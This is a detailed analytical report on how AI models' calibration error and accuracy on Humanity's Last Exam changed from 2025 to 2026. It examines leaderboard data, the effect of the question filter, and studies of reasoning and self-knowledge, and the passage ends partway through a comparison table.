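The table gives the accuracy of 25 models and the calibration error of 24 of them. Eight of the 2025 results, including all five for the launch models, come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. All other figures come from Scale Labs. The launch models' figures are for the final set of 2,500 questions, so they differ slightly from those published in January 2025. From April 2025 onwards, each result was public by the date shown. The table omits leaderboard entries without a confirmed model name, including the two with the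 highest accuracy.

| Date | Model | Developer | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (launch) | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 2.7% | 89% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 4.1% | 84% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 4.6% | 88% |
| | o1 | OpenAI | 8.0% | 83% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | DeepSeek | 8.5% | 73% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | OpenAI | 18.1% | 57% |
| | o3 | OpenAI | 20.3% | 34% |
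| August 2025 | Nova Pro | Amazon | 4.4% | 80% |
| | Mistral Medium 3 | Mistral AI | 4.5% | 77% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 5.7% | 83% |
| | Claude 4 Sonnet | Anthropic | 7.8% | 75% |
| | GLM 4.5 | Z.ai | 8.3% | 79% |
| | DeepSeek-R1-0528 (text questions only) | DeepSeek | 14.0% | 78% |
| | Qwen3-235B Thinking (text questions only) | Alibaba | 15.4% | 78% |
| | gpt-oss-120b (text questions only) | OpenAI | 15.5% | 76% |
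| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 21.6% | 72% |
| | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 25.3% | 50% |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 24.4% | 67% |
| | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 31.6% | 49% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 34.4% | 46% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 36.2% | 47% |
| | Muse Spark | Meta | 40.6% | 50% |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 44.3% | 38% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 46.4% | 51% |
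| December 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 46.1% | not listed |

All of these calibration errors come from the exam's makers, and none from the company that built the model.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

GPT-4o got 68 of the 2,500 questions right, fewer than the roughly 120 expected from blind guessing, largely because the makers had kept only questions that leading models of the time failed. Its calibration error of 89% means its average confidence was above 80%. On a scale from 0 to 1, no gap between confidence and accuracy can exceed 1, so the average gap is at least the average squared gap, which is 0.89 squared, or 0.79. Adding the model's accuracy of about 0.03 gives an average confidence above 0.80.

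The other launch models did somewhat better, but their errors were still large. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest, 73%, on the text questions alone. In the preprint, Phan and colleagues wrote that calibration errors were above 70% for all models. The *Nature* article says "most models" because its results include GPT-5, which came out after the exam and had an error of 50%.

On Scale AI's leaderboard of 7 August 2025, 26 of the 33 entries had a calibration error above 70%. Many of the models tested after launch, such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, had results similar to those of the launch models.

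More accurate models did not always have lower calibration error. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, its accuracy on the text questions rose from 8.5% to 14.0%, but so did its calibration error, from 73% to 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about eight times as many questions correctly as GPT-4o and still had a calibration error of 72%.

That summer, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had the widest gap in calibration error among models with similar accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 21.6% of the questions right and o3 got 20.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, but their calibration errors were 72% and 34%. o3's confidence had no strong visible relationship to whether it was right, so its much lower error alone doesn't show that it was better at judging its answers.

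The *Nature* article lists Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 separately from the launch models because their developers could have seen the questions. A model that had learned some of the answers in training could give them correctly with high confidence, which would tend to raise its accuracy and lower its calibration error. The benchmark's makers keep a private set of questions to check for this, but Scale Labs don't publish any model's results on it, so readers can't tell from the public figures how much of the later improvement, if any, came from exposure to the questions.

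### The leaderboard in December 2026

In early December 2026, Scale's leaderboard had 55 entries and showed a calibration error for 53 of them. Of those errors, 25 were above 70%, so errors that high were no longer the majority.

The leaderboard keeps old results, which hides how much newer models differ from earlier ones. Of the 33 entries from August 2025, 31 were still there in December 2026 with the same figures. Another 24 had been added, and 22 of these listed a calibration error. Only one of those 22 errors was above 70%. The median error was 77% on the August 2025 leaderboard and 51% among the later additions.

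Sorting the December entries by accuracy gives a similar pattern.

| Accuracy | Entries with a calibration error | Average error | Lowest and highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 80% | 69% and 89% |
| 10% to 20% | 13 | 64% | 39% and 82% |
| 20% to 30% | 7 | 54% | 34% and 72% |
| 30% to 40% | 5 | 48% | 42% and 57% |
| Above 40% | 6 | 42% | 20% and 51% |

The average calibration error falls with each higher accuracy band, although higher accuracy alone would explain part of the drop. Errors also vary widely within each band. The lowest error in the 10% to 20% band, 39%, is lower than those of three of the six models with accuracy above 40%.

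The top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The next five entries had accuracies between 44.3% and 46.5%, and are tied for second place because Scale Labs ranks one model above another only if the 95% confidence intervals of their accuracies don't overlap. Their calibration errors differed widely, with one entry at 20%, the lowest on the leaderboard, GPT-5.4 Pro at 38%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and another entry both at 51%. The remaining entry, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had no calibration error listed.

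HLE accuracy gives no good reason to prefer any of these models, but calibration error might. A user who took Gemini 3.1 Pro's percentages literally on these questions would be misled much more than one who did the same with GPT-5.4 Pro.

Calibration didn't improve smoothly across successive models from the same developer either. Google's Pro models had the most regular decline in calibration error among the three largest American developers, from 88% to 72% to 51%. OpenAI's error fell from 89% for GPT-4o to 83% for o1 and 34% for o3, then rose to 50% for GPT-5 and fell to 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Anthropic's fell from 84% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 75% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, then was 47% for Opus 4.7. The models differ in size and amount of reasoning, so these sequences are a rough guide to what each developer's training changed.

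### How exact the figures are

Scale Labs gives a margin of about two points either way for the leading models' accuracy, but none for their calibration error. A rough check is possible for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had an accuracy of 45.90% and a calibration error of 50% in Scale AI's February 2026 figures, and 46.44% and 51% in the May figures. If the two sets of figures came from separate runs, the error was quite stable. Either way, the one-point difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is too small to be meaningful.

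All the calibration errors may be slightly too low, because the leaderboard repeats the figures for o1 and o4-mini that are below the possible minimum. If the cause is a missing top bin and it affects the other entries too, GPT-4o's error would be about 91% instead of 89%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's about 52% instead of 51%. These changes wouldn't affect any of the comparisons above.

The lowest calibration error on the leaderboard, 20%, deserves more caution because the accuracy listed with it, 46.50%, is not a possible score on 2,500 questions. Each right answer adds exactly 0.04 percentage points, so every possible score is a multiple of 0.04. Of the other 54 scores, only Kimi K2.5's 24.37% is not.

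Kimi K2.5's score probably covers only the text questions, since its margin of error fits a run of about 2,160 answers. The 2.00-point margin on the 46.50% score fits a run of about 2,400 answers, which would mean that about 100 questions are missing, though the reason is less clear. If those responses lacked an answer or a stated confidence, counting them as wrong at 100% confidence, as the standard rule requires, would lower accuracy to about 44.6% and raise the calibration error to about 28%, still the lowest on the leaderboard.

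A more innocent explanation is that someone may have typed in a result already rounded to one decimal place, as 46.5 with a margin of 2.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure from February, 45.90%, is also impossible on 2,500 questions, and was later replaced by a possible one. People do seem to make mistakes when filling in the leaderboard. In August 2025, one entry had an accuracy of 7.24% with a margin of 76 points, and a calibration error of 76%. Someone had almost certainly entered the calibration error as the margin.

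Determining which explanation is right would require the individual answers. Without them, the 20% figure is better evidence that a model can score well below 40% on this measure than of the exact size of the improvement.

### Where accuracy stands now

Other testers have reported higher accuracy on the original exam than the 54.8% at the top of Scale's leaderboard. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, announced on 1 September that Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 59.1%, beating the previous best of 55.5% from Claude Fable 5. Its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* later listed Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 61.4%.

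Some of these scores come from more than one model. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default fallback, which sends requests flagged for safety reasons to an older Claude model. The older model produced about 4% of the output across all of Artificial Analysis's tests. This hardly affects accuracy, but a calibration error measured this way would combine the confidence of different models.

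At these accuracies, the original exam is becoming less useful for comparing the best models. When the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling in September 2026, Scale Labs described it as a way for researchers to move on once leading models reach the original's "noise ceiling". Mistakes in the answer key limit the score that even a model with perfect knowledge could get.

Many of the newest results are therefore for HLE-Diamond, the refined subset of 1,000 questions. By early December 2026, these were among the published scores:

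| Model | Developer | HLE-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 80.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 72.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 71.3% |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 44.9% |
| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | 43.7% |

The leading scores were considerably lower only weeks earlier, on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. The newer figures may come from a different test set-up, so the real rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 may be less than 20 points. Even so, the leading models now get most of the questions right, whereas in January 2025 "probably wrong" was the correct judgement on almost every answer a model gave.

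HLE-Diamond scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the full exam. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Opus 5.5 got 61.4% on the original and 68% on Diamond, while Fable 5.1 scored only about one point higher on Diamond. Diamond also has a different mix of questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, and the leading models score lower on the knowledge questions. Opus 5.5 got 78% of the reasoning questions and 58% of the knowledge questions right, while GPT-6 Astra got 78% and 50%.

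With a difference that large, a well-calibrated model should be more confident on reasoning questions than on knowledge questions. If GPT-6 Astra stated 64% confidence on every Diamond question, it would be 14 points underconfident on the reasoning questions and 14 points overconfident on the knowledge questions. Its calibration error over the whole subset would still be close to zero, because the calculation groups answers only by stated confidence. Calculating the error separately for each half would reveal the problem.

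### No calibration errors for the newest scores

None of these HLE-Diamond scores comes with a calibration error. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed the top three Diamond accuracies on its overview page as 60.6%, 55.0% and 53.2% (the last for Google's Gemini 4 Argon), with margins of about three points. The page doesn't show calibration for any other test either, so Scale Labs may simply have left it out.

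Artificial Analysis does not include calibration in its scoring, so a model could become much more overconfident on HLE-Diamond without losing points. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a model gets one attempt at each HLE-Diamond question, without tools, and a language model checks whether the answer is equivalent to the correct one. The result counts for 10% of the company's overall index of model ability. The company also includes hallucination in the index, but measures it on AA-Omniscience, a separate set of 3,000 questions.

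In the same October update, Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam with Diamond in its index. If other testers do the same, the published record of calibration on HLE could stop just as models start getting most of the questions right. Scale's leaderboard for the original exam already lacks a calibration error figure for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is marked as new and has an accuracy of 46.12%.

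Even if a calibration error were published, a low value would not necessarily show good calibration at these accuracies. If Claude Fable 5.2 stated 100% confidence for every Diamond question, its calibration error would be about 20%, equal to the lowest error on the original exam's leaderboard.

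## Whether lower errors show better self-knowledge

The first large drop in calibration error on HLE came with OpenAI's o3, which had an error of 34% in April 2025, compared with 83% for its predecessor, o1. Han and colleagues, who ran both models at Scale AI, looked for signs that o3 had much better self-knowledge, the ability to tell which of its own answers were probably wrong, and found very few.

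On HLE, o3's stated confidence averaged 55%, compared with 93% for o1. The gap between average confidence and accuracy was about 50 percentage points smaller for o3. Lower confidence accounts for 38 of those points and higher accuracy for the other 12.

### Scale AI's checks on o3

In one check, Han and colleagues kept each model's answers but replaced its stated confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100. Random numbers contain no information about which answers are right, so a model with any self-knowledge should have a clearly lower calibration error with its own confidences.

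| Model | Error with its own confidence | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 83% | 45% |

o3 did not do significantly better than random, and the other three did much worse. Random numbers do well here because they average 50%. When a model gets most questions wrong, almost anything that brings its confidence down from 90% will lower the error.

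The exact two-point margin for o3 isn't reliable. If confidence is random and spread evenly over the scale, accuracy is about the same in every bin, and the error should be roughly √((0.5 − *a*)² + 1/12), where *a* is accuracy as a fraction and 1/12 is the variance of the random confidence values. This gives 41% for o3, so the reported 36% looks too low, as do several other figures in the post.

By the same formula, random confidence would give two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro, an error of about 30%, but their actual errors are 51% and 38%. Of the six entries on Scale's leaderboard with more than 40% accuracy and a listed calibration error, only the one with the doubtful 20% figure has a lower error than random confidence would give.

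A model's confidence can still be useful even if its calibration error is higher than that of random numbers. Suppose a model gets 46% of the questions right, and states 95% confidence for every right answer and 85% for every wrong one. Its calibration error would be about 63%, yet a user could perfectly separate the right answers from the wrong ones by their stated confidence.

Plotting accuracy against confidence is therefore a better test. Han and colleagues sorted the answers into ten ranges of confidence, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and calculated the accuracy in each. If o3's confidence separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones, accuracy should have risen with confidence, but the researchers saw no strong relationship. o3's confidence was spread almost evenly, so each range held about 250 answers and each accuracy figure had a margin of error of about five percentage points either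 way. That margin could obscure a slight rise in accuracy, but not the steep rise that calibration requires.

The models were run on GSM8K to test whether o3 was underconfident in general. On these easy problems, o4-mini was well calibrated, with an error of 3%, while o3 was underconfident by about 13 points. o3's lower confidence therefore reduced its calibration error on HLE but increased it on GSM8K.

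Researchers who read o3's responses found no obvious pattern in when it stated low confidence. To learn why it did, they changed the prompt to ask for an explanation of the confidence score. o3 still gave no explanation, but its scores between 0% and 50% disappeared, and its calibration error on GSM8K fell from 24% to 9%. The other models' calibration errors stayed the same.

This result makes it hard to interpret o3's low scores as doubts about particular answers, because it's unclear why such doubts would disappear after a request that o3 didn't follow. The post gives no HLE results for the new prompt, so o3's 34% might depend just as much on the prompt's wording.

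Han and colleagues found that all four models stated lower average confidence on HLE than on GSM8K, and they take this as a sign that the models are not completely uncalibrated.

| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on HLE | Confidence on GSM8K | Confidence on HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 20.3% | 84% | 55% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 18.1% | 99% | 77% |
| o3-mini (text questions only on HLE) | 96.2% | 13.4% | 100% | 96% |
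| o1 | 96.4% | 8.0% | 100% | 93% |

o3's confidence fell by 29 points while its accuracy fell by 76, so the adjustment was in the right direction but far too small. Distinguishing hard questions from easy ones is also fairly simple. Recognising that a Palmyrene inscription is harder than a school arithmetic problem takes much less self-knowledge than recognising which of two inscriptions one has mistranslated.

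On another test, o3's average confidence was almost the same as on HLE, though its accuracy was much higher. *VMMU* (2025), which tests models on Vietnamese questions with images, reports an average confidence of 57% for o3, two points higher than on HLE. Its accuracy must have been at least 59%, some 40 points higher than on HLE, because o3 was the most accurate model compared, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average confidence of 93% and calibration error of 34% imply that Gemini got at least 59% of the questions right. *VMMU* asked for the confidence in a separate message after the answer, which may have affected the average. Still, a model whose confidence tends to average near 55% will look well calibrated on a test where it gets about half the questions right, whether or not it can tell which of its answers are right.

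The Scale AI study covered only four models, all from OpenAI. Han and colleagues list the fixed prompt on HLE as a limitation and say they would have liked to include questions between GSM8K and HLE in difficulty. No similar checks seem to be public for later models, so readers have only accuracy and calibration error to judge them by.

### More right answers or lower confidence

An overconfident model can lower its calibration error by getting more questions right or by stating lower confidence. A rough way to separate the two is to divide the calibration error by the error the model would have had if it had always stated 100% confidence, which is 100 minus its accuracy. A ratio of 1 means its confidence scores were no better than always stating 100%. Scale Labs doesn't publish this ratio, so the values below were calculated for this report from the published figures.

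| Model | Error if it always stated 100% | Actual error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 89% | 0.91 |
| o1 | 92% | 83% | 0.90 |
| o3 | 80% | 34% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 56% | 38% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 88% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 72% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 54% | 51% | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 84% | 0.88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 92% | 75% | 0.81 |
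| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 46% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 47% | 0.74 |

Higher accuracy accounts for all of the steady decline in calibration error among Google's Pro models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error would have been only about three points higher if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro have nearly the same ratio, so the 12-point fall in error between them also comes from higher accuracy. But both have a much lower ratio than GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 Pro's error is 51 points lower than GPT-4o's. With GPT-4o's ratio, its error would have been about 51%, so higher accuracy explains about 38 points of the improvement and lower confidence the other 13. Anthropic's ratio fell from 0.88 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.70 for Opus 4.6, which suggests a substantial reduction in overconfidence.

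Across the whole leaderboard, the median ratio was 0.85 in August 2025 and 0.74 among the models added later. Higher accuracy accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall in median calibration error between those two groups. The most accurate entry has a ratio of 0.86, so it is about as overconfident, relative to its accuracy, as a typical model from mid-2025.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found the same dependence on accuracy when they compared tests instead of models. They ran four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on five sets of questions. Each model's expected calibration error was lower on the sets where it was more accurate. The correlation ranged from −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to −1, a perfect straight line, for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They point out that this pattern appears when a model states high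 confidence regardless of the question. For a well-calibrated model, the correlation would be close to zero.

A model's calibration error can fall a long way without further training. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports results for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking on a group of faulty HLE questions before and after they were corrected. Accuracy rose from 14% to 48%, and calibration error fell from 79% to 44%. The ratio of calibration error to the share of wrong answers fell only from 0.92 to 0.85, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from more of the model's answers being marked right.

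The ratio cannot show whether a model lowered its confidence on the right questions. By Scale AI's figures, o3's own confidence gives a ratio of 0.43, and random confidence would give 0.45. Small differences in the ratio also mean little, because it falls as accuracy rises even if confidence stays fixed. A model that always states 90% confidence has a ratio of 0.89 at 5% accuracy and 0.82 at 45%.

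Measuring discrimination on HLE would require knowing the stated confidence for each answer and whether it was marked correct. A Stanford collection of HLE results shows whether each answer from 19 systems was marked correct, but doesn't include the stated confidences.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small language model trained to estimate its chance of success as it carried out tasks in a simulated household. The model succeeded about 6% of the time by the paper's step-by-step count. Its average confidence fell from 48% before training to between 8% and 16% afterwards, depending on the method.

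The paper attributes much of the resulting fall in calibration error to the model learning how rarely it succeeds. AUROC, which depends only on how the confidences rank the cases, rose by 0.05 to 0.10 in the early steps. So the training also modestly improved the model's ability to tell success from failure, which the calibration error alone could not have shown.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

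A model that reasons at length before answering has more chances to notice that something is wrong. HLE's results don't settle whether this makes its stated confidence more accurate. o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reason at length, but their ratios are 0.90, 0.43 and 0.92. The more careful comparisons come from other tests, most of which are easier.

The most favourable evidence is from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on all three measures (expected calibration error, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of the 36 comparisons. That count may be slightly off, because the published tables give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode in every column.

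Higher accuracy doesn't explain the whole advantage. On factual questions from NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its counterpart got 64%, but GLM-Z1 had a lower calibration error (21% against 25%) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64). This is better evidence of self-knowledge than anything on the HLE leaderboard, because GLM-Z1's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better even though it got fewer right.

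Yoon and colleagues tested which part of the reasoning mattered by editing the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asking again for its answer and confidence. On TriviaQA, cutting the passages where the model explored alternatives or backtracked raised the expected calibration error from 4% to 16% and lowered AUROC from 0.78 to 0.73, while accuracy hardly changed.

Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model worse calibrated but better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The calibration error rose from 4% to 11%, while AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The model now stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time. Those numbers were too high overall, but answers at 95% were generally right and answers at 65% were generally wrong.

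When Yoon and colleagues made models reason for longer by appending the word "Wait" to their reasoning, calibration did not reliably improve. The reasoning models rarely stated less than 55% confidence. A model that did the same on HLE would be overconfident unless it answered more than half of the questions correctly, which only the very latest models do.

Mei and colleagues got less encouraging results on hard questions when they ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut the expected calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, extra reasoning raised accuracy only slightly and calibration error considerably more.

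They then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. The model's accuracy on these is zero, so its calibration error equals its average confidence. Average confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort, so more reasoning made both models surer of wrong answers. HLE probably contains both questions that more reasoning helps with and questions that it doesn't, since longer reasoning should solve some of the mathematics problems but will rarely help a model answer a question about an obscure fact it never learned.

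Mei and colleagues gave each model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws before stating its confidence. This reduced the overconfidence of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that on two sets of difficult questions, longer chains of reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. This is compatible with the finding that more reasoning raises confidence, because it compares short and long reasoning on different questions, whereas Mei and colleagues varied the effort on the same questions. Models tend to write more when a question is hard, so a model can state lower confidence on the questions where it reasons longest and still state higher confidence on them than if it had stopped sooner.

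*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) also reports that longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident. The model had to guess how confident climate scientists were in statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and it counted as overconfident if it guessed too high. The experiment did not measure the model's confidence in its own guesses, so the result has less bearing on HLE than the title suggests.

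GPT-5's Brier score seems to stop improving beyond the standard reasoning effort. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort (lower is better). The score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so the improvement from low to standard effort doesn't necessarily show better self-knowledge.

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) avoids that problem by comparing two confidence estimates for the same answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first estimated their chance of solving a problem without attempting it. They then solved it step by step, saw their own answer again and estimated the chance that it was right.

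| Model and task | Expected calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 38.1% | 31.5% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 48.3% | 28.6% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 18.8% | 10.8% | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 34.1% | 47.2% | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Claude's results on mathematics show a real improvement in self-knowledge. Before it attempted the problems, its confidence was no better than chance at separating those it would get right from those it would get wrong. After it attempted them, its AUROC was 0.79. On logic puzzles, however, working through the problems made Claude's confidence worse on both measures.

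GPT-5.4's results on logic puzzles look more like o3's. Its calibration error fell by almost 20 points, and accuracy can't be the reason because the answers were the same. But its AUROC rose by only 0.01, far less than the margin of error. GPT-5.4's confidence moved much closer to its accuracy, but the model hardly improved at picking out the wrong answers.

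## How choosing questions that models fail affects the result

Humanity's Last Exam tested every question on several leading models before accepting it, and rejected most of those the models got right. This filter lowered accuracy at launch, as intended. It also raised the calibration error, because even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident on a test made up of questions it got wrong.

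### How the filter worked

When a contributor entered a question, the submission system tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question without answer options passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since a model can pick the right option by luck.

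Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 submission attempts and sent about 13,000 of them to human reviewers. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, review left about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose the 2,500 public questions. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to change details of the question, such as the number of options, to make a lucky answer less likely.

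The rule for passing considered only whether the models' answers were right. It ignored how confident the models were.

### A calibrated model on a test of its own mistakes

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. Someone then builds a test from those 200. If the model repeats its answers with the same confidence, it has 0% accuracy at 80% confidence, and its calibration error is 80%. The model has not changed, but the test leaves out the 800 questions it answered correctly, which had justified its confidence.

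The effect is smaller for a model that varies its confidence, because it makes most of its mistakes at low confidence. The hypothetical model below is also perfectly calibrated on 1,000 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 |

On a test of only the 270 questions it got wrong, this model would have an average confidence of 47% and a calibration error of about 55%. A model with perfect discrimination that stated 0% confidence for every wrong answer would have no calibration error.

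Randomness can weaken the effect too. If the model in the first example had an independent 80% chance of success each time it tried a question, it would get about 160 of the 200 right on a second attempt, and its calibration error would almost vanish. This didn't happen on HLE, where the four main filter models got only 2.7% to 8.0% right on the final exam.

The submission figures put a rough limit on the error the filter alone could create. About 19% of attempts passed, so each filter model was wrong on at least about that share. A model that was calibrated over all the attempts would therefore have had an average confidence of at most 81%. Its error on the questions that passed would have been largest, at about 81%, if it had stated 81% confidence every time. If its confidence had been spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the error would have been about 41%.

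GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 88%, so both were probably overconfident on the contributors' questions before any filtering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84%) and o1 (83%) are too close to the limit to tell, because the counts are approximate. The calculation also assumes that reviewers didn't favor the questions on which models were most confident. Contributors were offered prize money and tried to write questions the models would get wrong, so a model could be overconfident on their questions and still be calibrated on the questions people normally ask.

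### Models that were not in the filter

If HLE mainly captured mistakes specific to the models used to filter its questions, other models should have scored noticeably higher. Phan and colleagues' results on the text questions allow a fair comparison because all eight launch models were tested on them.

| Model | In the filter? | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% | 88% |
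| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 87% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% | 84% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4% | 80% |

The models used to filter the questions had an average calibration error of 85.5%, compared with 81% for the other models. The other models' higher accuracy accounts for most of that difference. Grok 2 had the highest error of the eight models and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest, though neither model's developer had a model in the filter.

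So being in the filter made little difference, but this doesn't show that filtering itself made little difference, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 earlier models in turn to filter four sets of language questions. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the questions that were easy for a strong model were removed, no model scored above 45%, including those not used in the filtering.

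Models built on the same base as the filter model lost the most accuracy. Phang and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, but a fall in accuracy that large would make almost any confident model look overconfident. They also found that filtering kept a disproportionate share of questions on which human annotators disagreed, which is a reason for caution about HLE's answer key.

Later models are a better test, because they can solve many of the questions that the models used for filtering failed. *HLE-Verified* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 40.4% of the text questions right and had a calibration error of 56%. If it had stated 100% confidence in every answer, its error would have been about 60%. The filter can't explain why a model that fails three questions in five has an error so close to 60%. Google could have seen the public questions, but this would more likely have lowered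 the error than raised it.

The filter could still account for part of the calibration error in Gemini 3 Pro and other later models, since questions that six models failed in 2024 are probably harder than average for later models too. To measure this effect, researchers could run a model on a random sample of all 70,000 attempts, including the rejected ones, and compare its calibration there with its calibration on HLE. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

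### Whether a model should have known better

The makers answer that a model should still identify questions beyond its ability and lower its confidence. This is convincing for questions that are visibly hard. A model can identify a question about the medieval pronunciation of a psalm as one that calls for rare expertise, whether or not other models have already failed it. If it usually gets such questions wrong, it should not state 85% confidence.

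The reply works less well for questions that look ordinary. HLE's instructions allowed first-round reviewers to accept a question below graduate level if the models had failed it. Little in such a question indicates that a model is likely to get it wrong, so a confident mistake may be a rare failure of a judgement that is usually sound. The exam probably contains few such questions, because the second-round scoring guide placed easy questions that models got wrong below the level for inclusion.

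Someone using a model needs to know how often its answers at 80% confidence are right on the questions they ask it. HLE can't measure this because its creators removed most of the questions that models would have answered correctly.

### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Models are also overconfident on hard questions that nobody selected to make them fail. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following a research plan registered in advance. The sets included science trivia, reading comprehension and logic problems from the American law school admission test. Across all six sets, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy.

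Whether the models were overconfident or underconfident depended on how difficult the questions were. Almost all the models were underconfident on the science and reading questions, which were easy for them. They were overconfident on the logic problems, where their average accuracy was 58.6%.

These sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another, LifeEval, in which they could change the difficulty and little else. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then guesses their age at death. It also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death. US government life tables give the correct probability, so the result doesn't depend on an answer key that might contain errors.

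| Allowed margin | Average confidence | Actual chance of being right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | 24.6 points too high |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | 11.5 points too low |

From the hardest to the easiest questions, the models' actual chance of answering correctly rose by 82 percentage points, but their confidence rose by only 46.

The next table sets the LifeEval results of five of the models beside their HLE results.

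| Model | HLE accuracy | HLE calibration error | LifeEval accuracy | LifeEval expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 54.5% | 8.5% |
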